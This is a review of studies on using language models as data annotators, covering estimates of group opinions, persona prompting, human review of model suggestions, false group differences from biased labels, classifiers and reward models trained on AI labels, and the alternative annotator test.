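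People did worst when they estimated the views of another group, especially when women estimated men's. Amin and colleagues suggest that two errors reinforce each other, because people picture an unrepresentative part of the other group and also project their own standard onto it. If each error is −10 percentage points, the squared error is 0.04 when they are combined, twice the 0.02 from squaring them separately and adding the results. The models' errors varied less between groups, as this explanation predicts, but the experiment didn't measure the two human errors separately.

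### Rarer groups and differences between groups

A model's estimates may get worse for groups that appear less often in its training data. Amin and colleagues tested this with DICES-350, a version of the DICES dataset that Lora Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023. It contains 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. More than 100 people, whose gender, race, age and education were recorded, rated the safety of each conversation. Movva and colleagues used the same conversations in their study of GPT-4.

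GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, generally had higher error for less common racial groups and for more specific groups. In a wider test, all 16 models did worse as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But for several models, error fell as the target narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men and then to Generation Z men with a high school education or less.

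Some of the increase probably comes from noise in the human labels, since more specific groups have fewer raters. With a 70/30 split, the sampling variance is 0.004 for 50 raters and 0.021 for 10, so the measured error would rise by 0.017 even if the model's estimates were equally good for both groups. Every rater in DICES-350 judged every conversation, so a few unusually strict raters would also look like a consistent bias in the model. The error fell for Generation Z despite the smaller panels, which suggests that panel size isn't the only influence.

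A low error for each group doesn't show that a model can tell groups apart. Suppose 70% of women and 60% of men find a comment toxic, and a model answers 65% for both. It is only 5 points out each time but misses the whole difference. Amin and colleagues therefore correlated the predicted differences between groups with the actual ones across comments:

| Estimator | Women compared with men | Men compared with non-binary people |
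|---|---|---|
| People estimating their own group | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.34 | Similar to people |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.17 (average of both comparisons) | 0.05 |

People and the best models predicted about equally well how women's labels would differ from men's. People were significantly better than several models at predicting how men's labels would differ from non-binary people's. The evidence for this human advantage is moderate, because the reported p-values were between 0.02 and 0.03 and the researchers tested 19 models. Neither people nor models could predict how women's labels would differ from non-binary people's, which the researchers attribute to how similar those labels were.

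None of these correlations is high, even for people. Predicting that most readers will dislike a comment is apparently much easier than predicting which readers will dislike it more.

### When reasoning replaces opinion with a rule

Reasoning sometimes made the estimates of group averages worse, as it did in the study of disagreement. Amin and colleagues compared models with their built-in reasoning on and off, then read examples of the reasoning about non-binary people's judgements. In these examples, the models often stopped estimating how many people would object and instead worked out whether the comment met a definition of toxicity, which the researchers call "criterion drift".

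One comment included the phrase "men are trash". Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that 42% of them would call the comment toxic, but 89% did. Its reasoning about the comment's target was sound but didn't address how people react to hostility.

This drift lowered the estimates, which made some models more accurate and others less so. Non-binary people called the comments toxic 63% of the time on average. Qwen3 8B estimated 79% without reasoning, so reasoning brought its estimate closer. Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano estimated 61% and 59% without reasoning, so reasoning moved them further away.

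The analysis of the reasoning was preliminary, but it agrees with what Ni and colleagues found in R1's reasoning about guidelines. The prompts may contribute, since the standard prompt in the toxicity study included definitions of five categories and five levels of toxicity before the request for a percentage. However, people received the same definitions, and the open-weight GPT models had a higher error when the prompt omitted them.

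### Playing a role or predicting a reaction

Asking a model to predict a group's reaction may work better than sociodemographic prompting. In Occhipinti and colleagues' study, such prompting rarely brought models' labels closer to those of the named group. Amin and colleagues cite work by Meister and colleagues in which models described the distribution of opinions more accurately than they reproduced it through role-play.

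Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, combined the two approaches on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Qwen 3 14B with five pairs of groups: men and women, White and Black people, Christians and atheists, liberals and conservatives, and straight and gay people. They gave the model an identity and asked it either to judge a comment as that person or to predict the other group's view, as in "You are a man. Would women consider the following comment to be hate speech?"

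Asking Llama to predict the other group's labels, rather than give its persona's own view, brought its labels closer to that group's majority in nine of ten cases. When it played a man, its kappa with women's majority labels rose from 0.17 to 0.44. When it played a White person, its kappa with Black annotators' labels rose from 0.17 to 0.47. Kappa for Nemo and Qwen stayed near zero with both prompts.

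This is weaker evidence for perspective-taking than it seems, because there is no particular reason to expect a man's own view to match women's labels. A direct test would compare a model playing a woman with a model predicting women's labels, and the published figures allow a rough version of this. Llama's labels when playing a woman had a kappa of 0.04 with the majority of all annotators, compared with 0.37 for a man's predictions about women.

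So prediction seems to work better than role-play for Llama, but leaving out the identity may work better still. Without any identity in the prompt, Llama's kappa with the human majority was between 0.50 and 0.73, although on a different selection of comments. The prediction prompt may mainly have restored some of the agreement that role-play had reduced.

Piot and Parapar also measured whether a model's labels differ between two identities as much as the real groups' labels do. Kappa between the real groups' majority labels ranged from 0.65 for Christians and atheists, and for men and women, to 0.86 for straight and gay people. Nemo came closest to this pattern on four of the five pairs, with kappas of 0.67 to 0.88 between the labels it gave when playing each identity. For liberals and conservatives, its kappa was 0.33, compared with 0.81 for the real groups.

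Yet Nemo's labels in those roles had kappas between −0.10 and −0.02 with the other group's real labels. Two simulated groups can agree with each other as often as two real groups do without resembling either real group. The near-zero values are also odd because Nemo had a kappa of 0.30 with the human majority on this corpus in Piot and colleagues' earlier study. The identity prompts may have disrupted its answers in a way unrelated to the groups.

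Llama's predictions for men and for women, by contrast, were too similar, with a kappa of 0.86 compared with 0.65 between real men and women. Piot and Parapar acknowledge that such high agreement may come from understating real differences.

Human annotators' agreement with other people changed when comments were about the annotators' own group. Black annotators' majority labels agreed with other people's more on comments about Black people (kappa 0.67) than on other comments (0.47). Gay annotators showed a similar rise, while men's and women's agreement with others fell when a comment targeted their own gender. Llama reproduced the rises for Black and gay annotators but also produced one for White annotators, whose actual agreement fell. The other two models reproduced little of the human pattern.

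Other studies of role-play have also had discouraging results. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) reports that the people simulated by three models did not match real people from the same demographic groups and agreed closely with one another. In a study of hate speech, Jradi and colleagues found that assigning models demographic identities lowered their confidence but did not bring their labels closer to people's.

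### Predicting one person's labels

Perhaps models need training to connect people's backgrounds with their labels. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Demographics* by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to predict individual labels for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Their data contained 147,297 labels from 2,614 people in the United States. Alongside each text, the model received one of the following:

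- nothing about the annotator;
- the annotator's age, gender, race and education;
- an arbitrary number that identified the annotator;
- both the number and the demographic details.

When the model predicted how annotators it had already seen would label new texts, their demographic details helped a little and their ID numbers helped much more. Adding the details to the ID numbers did not help further. An ID number lets the model connect a new text with that annotator's past labels and learn, for instance, that annotator 72 rarely finds anything offensive, even though the number itself contains no information about the person.

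Adding the demographic details to the text barely improved the model's predictions for people who were not in its training data. If the model had learned how age or race affects people's labels, those details should have improved its predictions for new people.

The researchers then looked for the source of the small gain on familiar annotators. Some annotators had a combination of traits that nobody else in the test data shared, such as the only non-binary White annotator aged 40 to 44 with a college degree in the intimacy data. Others had common combinations, such as the 16 White women aged 18 to 24 with college degrees. The demographic details helped mainly with the unique annotators, for whom they worked like an identifying number, and gave no consistent benefit for the others.

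Learning individual annotators' habits also helped the model predict the spread of labels. When it had the annotators' identifying numbers, its predicted distributions were closer to the real ones on texts that divided people. On most tasks, these predictions were nearly as accurate as those for texts that people agreed about.

These results don't prove that background has no effect on how people read. The offensiveness data had only 183 annotators for training and 53 for testing, a small number for learning how four traits combine. But the sentiment data had 1,036 annotators for training, and demographic details didn't help there either. The study also left out traits that may be more relevant, such as political views or experience of harassment.

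### Whose labels are hardest to predict?

Models trained on people's past labels predict some people better than others. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, trained 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and tested them on labels they had held back. They didn't prompt language models, because early trials were expensive and no more accurate. For each annotator, they calculated how often other people had labelled the same texts differently.

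Annotators who disagreed with others more often were harder to predict. An increase of one standard deviation in disagreement raised the squared error by 0.025 of the squared range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is 0.4 squared points, enough to raise a typical error from 1 point to about 1.2. The result held no matter which family of algorithms the researchers left out.

Lowmanstone and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards people with popular opinions. Part of this bias is hard to avoid, because an algorithm with little information about a person does best by predicting close to the average. Carelessness may also contribute, since people who answer at random will often disagree with others, and no algorithm can predict random answers. To separate unusual views from careless answers, researchers would need to check whether annotators give the same labels when asked again.

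The amount of data from each annotator had no clear effect. Orlikowski and colleagues found a large benefit from past labels, but they compared having a person's past labels with having none, whereas every annotator here had at least one label in the training data. People who label many texts may also differ from those who label few, so the lack of a clear effect here doesn't show that a person's extra labels are useless.

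### Why averages are easier than individuals

A model can predict averages well and individuals poorly, because people's differences cancel out in an average but not in a prediction about one person. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 70% of women and 65% of men would call a comment toxic. Its best prediction for any individual is still "toxic", which will be wrong for 30% of the women and 35% of the men.

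Knowing somebody's gender doesn't change that guess and barely reduces the uncertainty. In a group with equal numbers of women and men, the labels have a variance of about 0.22. The difference between the two averages accounts for 0.0006 of it, or about 0.3%, and the rest is variation within each gender. This fits the weak effects of demographic traits in Schäfer and colleagues' regressions.

Studies that predict a group's average label and studies that predict one person's label also set different standards for success. A model that is off by 20 points on the group's average can still beat the average of three or four human labels, because a sample that small gives a poor estimate. Predicting one person's label requires information about how that person differs from the rest of the group. The person's past labels contain some of that information, but a list of demographic traits contains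 very little.

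## What changes when model labels are used in place of human ones or beside them?

If a model's labels are biased in one direction, the bias can carry over to whatever people build from them. How much this matters depends on the use. In a recent German study, hate speech classifiers trained on model labels performed about as well as those trained on human labels. But when researchers use model labels to test hypotheses, even capable models often lead them to a different conclusion than human labels would.

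### People who review a model's suggestions

A common compromise is to let a model suggest labels and have people check them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. They pre-registered the experiment, which means they recorded their plan in advance.

In the main part, workers labelled 200 excerpts from recorded conversations about Covid-19 and vaccination in New York. They could choose any of 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" when a speaker mentioned relatives as a factor in a health decision. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a line of text or as highlighted answers. A label counted as correct if at least three of five people chose it.

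| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (text suggestions) |

The suggestions didn't save time, although workers who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how helpful they were. These workers reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, with small to medium effects. Their failure rate on the hidden check questions didn't change significantly, but those questions had nearly unanimous answers, so they could only detect serious misunderstandings.

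People accepted most of the suggested labels. Assuming they kept every suggestion they would have chosen anyway, they also accepted an estimated 68% to 78% of the suggested labels they would otherwise have left out. Telling them the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

The rise in GPT-4's F1 from 0.47 to 0.79 is circular, because its labels were the same in both comparisons and only the human labels used to score them changed. Suppose a model labels ten excerpts and people working unaided choose the same label for four of them. If other people see the model's suggestions and accept those four and four more, the model will seem to be right eight times out of ten without having improved. Llama 3.1 70B's F1 rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people reviewed its own suggestions.

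Agreement between annotators becomes misleading when they have all seen the same model suggestion. Their judgements are no longer independent, so their agreement partly measures how readily they accept suggestions.

Some of the accepted labels may have been improvements, since people can easily overlook one of 20 labels and a suggestion may remind them of it. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to test this. Agreement within the unaided crowd was also only low or medium, so the score of 0.47 may understate how good GPT-4's labels were. The experiment therefore shows that suggestions change people's labels, but not how many of the changes were mistakes.

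The changes were large enough to affect a study's findings. Unaided people gave the label "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, which made it the rarest of three personal motives for health decisions. When people saw GPT-4's text suggestions, they gave it to 19, and it tied for second most common.

### How mostly accurate labels can create a false finding

Researchers often use labels to compare groups. A model can label most texts correctly and still produce a false difference if its errors fall more heavily on one group. Suppose two forums are equally toxic according to human labels, but users of forum B swear more in friendly conversation. A model finds every toxic comment in both forums but also flags some of the harmless swearing:

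| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Toxic according to people | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Harmless comments that the model flags | 40 of 800 | 120 of 800 |
| Toxic according to the model | 240 (24%) | 320 (32%) |

The model is 92% accurate and has an F1 of 0.83, yet its labels make forum B look a third more toxic than forum A. This difference would be highly significant in a standard statistical test (p < 0.001). With only 100 comments per forum, the same eight-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.2, so labelling more comments makes the false result look more certain. If the 160 false alarms were split evenly between the forums, accuracy would be the same, but the model would label 28% of comments as toxic in both.

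In general, the share of a group's texts that a model labels toxic is:

model share = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Here *p* is the share of texts that people label toxic, *s* is the share of those texts that the model also flags, and *f* is the share of the remaining texts that it flags. If *s* and *f* are the same for both groups, the difference in the model's labels is the real difference multiplied by *s* − *f*. With *s* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.1, a difference of ten points becomes seven and is easier to miss. If *s* or *f* differs between the groups, a difference can appear, disappear or change direction.

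Something similar happened with real data in Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* They collected comments from the TikTok accounts of German political parties and labelled them for hostility towards immigrants. The table compares comments on the accounts of the far-right AfD and the conservative CDU/CSU:

| Source of labels | AfD: hostile | CDU/CSU: hostile | Difference in points |
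|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23.3% | 24.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, two-question prompt | 28.1% | 31.7% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.2, one-question prompt | 38.3% | 44.5% | 6.2 |
| Qwen3.5 with reasoning | 36.5% | 41.7% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5 without reasoning | 35.6% | 45.4% | 9.8 |

With 1,792 AfD comments and 1,435 CDU/CSU comments, the difference in hostility is significant under a standard test in all four sets of model labels but not in the human labels. A researcher could therefore use the model labels, but not the human ones, to report that the CDU/CSU account attracts more hostility than the AfD account.

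The smallest of the model differences may still be real, because sampling error alone leaves the human labels compatible with a gap of up to about four points. The percentages don't describe all the comments on these accounts, since the researchers used one set of GPT-5.2's labels to oversample hostile comments. But every row of the table covers the same comments, so this oversampling can't explain why the rows differ.

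### How often model labels change a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. They had 18 models label the texts from 37 tasks in published social science datasets, with several prompts each. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each one with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and treated the human result as correct.

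The researchers use "LLM hacking" to mean wrong conclusions caused by the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether intended or not. The term is modelled on "p-hacking", the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a difference that human labels didn't show | 26% | 29% | 26% | 8% |
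| Missed a difference that human labels showed | 32% | 37% | 59% | 93% |
| Found a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 37% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk is the sum of the three error rates divided by two, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. It ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest. Random labels rarely produce false differences because they don't depend on the group. Model labels produced them about three times as often, as we would expect if their errors differ between groups.

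Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average. Higher accuracy helped, but in one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. For several models and tasks, wrong conclusions were more likely than they would have been with random errors at the same F1. Task, model, F1, prompt style and the strength of the result together explained only 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong, so it is hard to predict which conclusions will be wrong.

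Researchers can also easily manipulate results on purpose through their choice of prompt and model. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. When they allowed only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%.

The 31% probably overstates the harm from using a model instead of a second group of annotators. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and model labels give 0.06, the study counts the second result as wrong, although the two are nearly the same. The rate of false positives approached 70% when the human p-value was close to 0.05. A second group of annotators would also have reversed some of these borderline results, but the study did not include one.

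We can also learn less about subjective tasks from the study than its range of topics suggests, because the researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed. They report no link between human agreement and the risk of a wrong conclusion. But after this filtering, agreement was perfect in most tasks where they could measure it, which left little variation to compare. Newer models may do better than the ones they tested, though the TikTok labels show that GPT-5.2 can still create a difference between groups.

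### Classifiers trained on model labels

Labelling errors matter less when training a classifier than when testing a hypothesis. Hakimi and colleagues compared human and model labels as training data. Six crowd workers answered two questions about each of 5,000 comments: does it refer to immigrants or immigration policy, and does it portray these groups negatively? A comment counted as hostile if both answers were yes. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 answered the same questions under the same guidelines.

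The researchers then fine-tuned four small language models on each set of labels. They tested the resulting classifiers on comments that three to six people had labelled. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 for hostile comments and F1 for all others:

| Training labels | Labelling cost | Macro-F1 across four classifiers | Average false alarms per missed hostile comment | Errors made with over 90% confidence |
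|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.725 to 0.740 | 2.1 | 2% to 14% |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.724 to 0.760 | – | – |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 to 0.771 | 2.2 | 11% to 30% |
| 24,774 from Qwen3.5 | About $73 | 0.724 to 0.748 | 3.2 | 21% to 39% |

GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful as the same number of human labels. A larger set of GPT-5.2 labels produced a better classifier than the human labels in three of four cases, at about a tenth of the cost. Scoring the classifiers against the split among annotators instead of the majority label gave the same pattern.

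The human training labels could have been better, because only one person labelled each comment. The six annotators had very different standards: the strictest called 37% of comments hostile and the most lenient 17.5%. The classifier therefore learned from a mixture of six standards but was tested against majority votes. GPT-5.2 applied one fairly consistent standard, which may explain some of its success. Several human labels per training comment might have reversed the result, but they would have widened the gap in cost.

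The wording of the questions strongly affected GPT-5.2's labels. It flagged 30% of the comments as anti-immigrant when asked a single question and 22% when asked two. For comments about welfare and economic competition, it flagged 62% with one question and 34% with two, while people flagged 33%. People also found the single question difficult, and their agreement was very low in a pilot study that used it (Fleiss's kappa of 0.175).

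Some large differences between topics don't show up in the overall scores. People considered 33% of 51 comments about border control hostile, while the models flagged between 78% and 96%, depending on the model and prompt. For classifiers trained on model labels, the topic's share of false alarms was four to five times its share of the test data, compared with 2.4 times for classifiers trained on human labels. Only about 11 test comments, or about 1%, were on this topic, so these ratios are imprecise and removing the topic barely changed F1.

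Similar overall rates for a topic don't guarantee agreement on individual comments either. Of 38 comments about Islam, GPT-5.2 flagged 63% and people flagged 66%, but their labels matched on only half.

On a sample of 120 comments, an independent expert agreed with the crowd's majority more often (88%) than with Qwen3.5 (76%). In 26 of its 29 disagreements with the expert, Qwen3.5 had flagged a comment that the expert considered acceptable. Some of these comments argued for restrictive immigration policies without clearly insulting immigrants.

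The classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Many moderation systems send only low-confidence decisions to people for review, so reviewers would catch fewer of these errors, even if the classifier made fewer errors overall.

### What a reward model learns from model preferences

Developers use a similar process to train chatbots. Annotators compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answers annotators prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score highly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) traces the use of AI preferences in this process to work by Bai and colleagues in 2022. Their reward model learned from AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

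*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that people prefer an answer and the probability that the AI annotator does. Suppose 45% of people prefer a direct answer to a cautious one, but an AI annotator chooses the direct answer 60% of the time. A developer combines 1,000 human labels with 9,000 AI labels, so the direct answer wins 58.5% of the comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, the gap between the scores of two answers is:

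score of answer 1 − score of answer 2 = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the share of comparisons that answer 1 wins. The human labels alone would put the direct answer 0.20 below the cautious one, but the combined labels put it 0.34 above. Adding more AI labels would move the gap closer to 0.41, the value for the AI annotator alone. A chatbot trained to maximise this score could learn to give the direct answer nearly every time, although most people prefer the cautious one.

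A trained reward model can score any number of new answers, so it becomes an annotator. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) therefore treats reward models and language models as annotators whose preferences researchers can compare with people's. Developers who use a language model to judge chatbots face the same problem without a training step. The judge may still rank the chatbots correctly if its errors are unrelated to the chatbots' errors, but a judge that favours direct answers will favour chatbots that give them.

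Some differences between AI and human preferences come from the order of the answers rather than their content. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports that AI annotators tended to choose whichever answer came second in the prompt. They agreed with people 63% of the time when people's preferred answer came first, and 69% when it came second. Showing each pair in both orders would cancel this bias on average, but wouldn't correct a preference for directness.

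AI help can also bring preference labels closer to existing human ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) separates pairs of answers with a fairly clear winner from more subjective pairs. It then reports how often different methods reproduced the original human label:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI and people together | 87% | 77% |
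| AI and people, with similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

On subjective pairs, the basic combination did barely better than people alone, but adding similar labelled examples raised agreement by seven points. The comparison would be partly circular if the original annotators had also used AI tools, as annotators did in the experiment with GPT-4's suggestions.

### Why more models don't add more viewpoints

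The models in a panel may be too similar to offer the range of views that a panel of people would. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) used 720 pairs of chatbot answers from an Anthropic dataset, half of them about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Thirty-three graduate students labelled the pairs, with two students for each pair, choosing the better answer and indicating how much better it was.

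The students agreed with each other only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.43. The models agreed with each other much more closely, with a weighted kappa above 0.8 for every pair tested except the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which reached 0.75. The models agreed with the students less than the students agreed with each other. Instruction-tuned models were closer to their own base versions than to people.

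This is limited evidence about how models judge answers. Most of the comparisons were between two versions of the same model, which share their pretraining. In this test, the researchers also inferred preferences from perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, instead of asking for them. They counted the answer with lower perplexity as the preferred one. Two models can predict the same sentences well without judging harm similarly. When the researchers did ask for preferences directly, the three larger models' answers correlated with people's at only 0.20 to 0.25, and the smallest model's didn't correlate at all. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

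Other studies support the same conclusion, though. The nine newer models that answered the hate speech questionnaire agreed with each other more than people did on the overall question. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's and Llama's labels had an average F1 of 0.62 when compared with each other, but below 0.50 when compared with unaided people's. One model's suggestions could therefore also make another model look more accurate than it is.

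Combining labels from several models does little to correct the errors the models share. If three models mislabel the same 20 of 100 texts, their majority vote will be wrong on all 20.

The problem is worse when the aim is to represent disagreement. If 30% of readers find a joke offensive but every model labels it harmless, the labels will show complete agreement, and adding more models will only make that agreement look better supported. Using models that disagree doesn't necessarily solve this. Four models almost never flagged the same Bengali comments as sarcastic, but there is no evidence that each matched a different group of readers. A model would add a viewpoint only if it differed from the others consistently and in a way that some group of people shares.

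Dsouza and Kovatchev also found almost no overlap between the answers that divided models and those that divided people. This seems to conflict with the political science study, in which models disagreed mostly where the coders did. Part of the reason may be that Dsouza and Kovatchev counted only large disagreements, which must be rare between models that agree so closely. They also had only two human labels per pair of answers and deliberately left "quality" undefined, whereas the political science coders applied written definitions.

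### When a model corrects a human label

Some human labels are mistakes that a model could find. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a method to find such mistakes in emotion and morality labels. It uses models' tendency to rely on prior knowledge, which the same research group had earlier described as a weakness.

The prompt contains several labelled examples, including the text the model has to label, so the model could simply copy the human label. If it gives a different one, the method flags the human label as a possible mistake and proposes the model's label as a correction. Seeing the human label should make the model more likely to repeat it, so in principle the model will reject only labels that strongly conflict with its defaults.

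Six student researchers then judged the results for emotion labels on tweets. When they compared an original label with the model's, the two appeared in random order:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels that the model kept: raters found them reasonable | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Human labels that the model rejected: raters found them reasonable | 4 of 30 | 12 of 39 |
| Raters preferred the model's correction to the human label | 41 of 56 | 31 of 39 |
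| Raters preferred the model's ordinary prediction to the human label | 28 of 60 | – |

The raters clearly preferred the corrections, but they had no preference for the labels GPT-4 gave without seeing the human ones. A model may therefore be better at spotting an implausible label than at labelling from scratch. But the raters accepted nearly a third of the labels GPT-4o mini rejected, so it was a fairly unreliable checker.

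These results are more persuasive than an increase in agreement after people see a model's suggestions, because the raters saw both labels and didn't know which was the model's. But the raters were all men aged 20 to 28 and colleagues of the researchers, so they may have interpreted the text in a way that the original annotators didn't. A stricter test would be to ask the original annotators whether they still accept their own labels, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did with pairs of sentences.

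The corrections made little difference to trained classifiers. On the tweets, F1 rose from 0.689 to 0.692 when the researchers corrected both the training and test labels, and fell to 0.680 when they corrected only the training labels. Training on the model's ordinary predictions lowered F1 much more, to 0.613 on the tweets and from 0.652 to 0.427 on Reddit comments.

A correction method based on a model's defaults could remove minority views. Chochlakis and colleagues found some evidence against this, because the models accepted different annotators' labels at similar rates and rejected majority-vote labels more often. The results were less reassuring for reclaimed slurs, which LGBTQ people sometimes use about themselves without hostility. The models reproduced labels less well when the labels assumed the writer belonged to the group than when they assumed an outsider. Such a model, if used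 to correct labels, could overturn those that correctly treat a reclaimed slur as harmless.

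## When can a model replace human annotators, and how can its labels be corrected?

Before using a model's labels, researchers can test the model against a few human annotators on a small sample of texts. Whether it passes depends mostly on the task, and it can pass even if it never gives the label that a large minority of people would choose. If researchers want to estimate an average, such as the share of comments that women find offensive, the model doesn't need to pass, because a modest number of human labels can correct its bias.

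### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror propose a test of whether a model agrees with a group of annotators about as well as one of its own members does. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 texts. The steps are:

1. Leave out one annotator, A. For each text, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as A, and the share who gave the same label as the model.
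2. Count the texts on which the model's share is at least as high as A's, and those on which A's share is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's percentage of texts is significantly higher than A's percentage minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the lower cost of model labels.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, then correct for having run several tests. The correction limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%.
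5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators the model beats. The model passes if this is at least 0.5.

Suppose that the model agrees with the other annotators better than A does on 10 of 100 texts, A agrees with them better on 25, and the two tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the model does at least as well as A on 75 texts and A does at least as well as the model on 90, a gap of 15 percentage points. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 20 points for experts, 15 for other trained annotators and 10 for crowd workers. If that gap held over enough texts, the model would beat A if A were an expert, but not if A were a crowd worker. The margin is larger for experts because their labels cost more.

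Whether a model passes can depend on the margin, which reflects how much quality the researcher is willing to give up to save money. With margins above 30 points, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and with margins below 5 points, nearly every model failed.

### Which tasks did models pass?

Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B on ten datasets. Two datasets contained images, which the last two models could not process. These are the zero-shot results:

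| Task | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings implied by restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about food, service, noise and ambience | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of news articles about climate change | 4 trained annotators | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts for chatbots | 13 trained annotators | 2 of 6 |
| Relation between two associated words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
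| Emotional support in replies to queer teenagers | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in images | 6 students | 2 of 4 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |

Among the more subjective tasks, models did best on restaurant reviews, where writers usually make their opinions plain. Two models also passed the test for summaries when the prompt included four labelled examples. No model passed the test for chatbot conversations with any of the prompts tried.

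A single result for a dataset can hide large differences between questions. The experts on emotional support answered ten questions about each reply. Five of the six models passed the test of whether a reply was sensitive, but none passed any of the tests of whether it suited the writer's mental state, offered reliable resources, seemed authentic or fully addressed the situation. Each test used only 88 replies, so some failures may reflect too little data. None of the ten datasets concerned hate speech or offensiveness.

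A model can also pass by giving almost every text the same score. When the summary task was split into four qualities, Mistral was the only model to pass on factual consistency. It gave the top score to 97% of summaries and people gave it to 89%, so Mistral tied with them most of the time. But its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.10. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to texts with rare labels, which would make it harder to pass this way.

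### How a minority view can disappear

Suppose five annotators each choose one of two labels for every text. A, B and C always agree with each other, and D and E always choose the other label. The majority's label varies between texts, and a model always gives that label.

If we leave out A, the remaining four annotators split two to two, so A and the model tie. The same happens with B and C. If we leave out D, the model matches three of the remaining four and D matches only one, so the model wins, as it does against E. With any margin above zero, the model beats all five annotators and passes. Yet a dataset labelled by this model would contain no trace of the view held by two people in five. (Strictly, the significance test isn't defined when every text gives the same result, but a few stray labels would fix that without changing the outcome.)

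A tie counts as a win only if the margin is above zero. Without a margin, the model would beat only D and E, for a winning rate of 0.4, and would fail.

The three-to-two split has another odd result. A model that always sided with D and E would also pass, because it would tie with everyone. Even a coin flip would pass. The test distinguishes between these models only when the split is more lopsided:

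| Model's labels | Annotators beaten: three-to-two split | Annotators beaten: four-to-one split |
|---|---|---|
| Always match the larger side | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Always match the smaller side | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Chosen by a coin flip | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A model that always gives the majority's label passes whether the annotators split three to two on every text or split that way on half the texts and agree on the rest. If the two labels are equally common, alpha is −0.2 in the first case, and such low agreement would be a warning sign. In the second case alpha is 0.40, which is quite normal for a subjective task.

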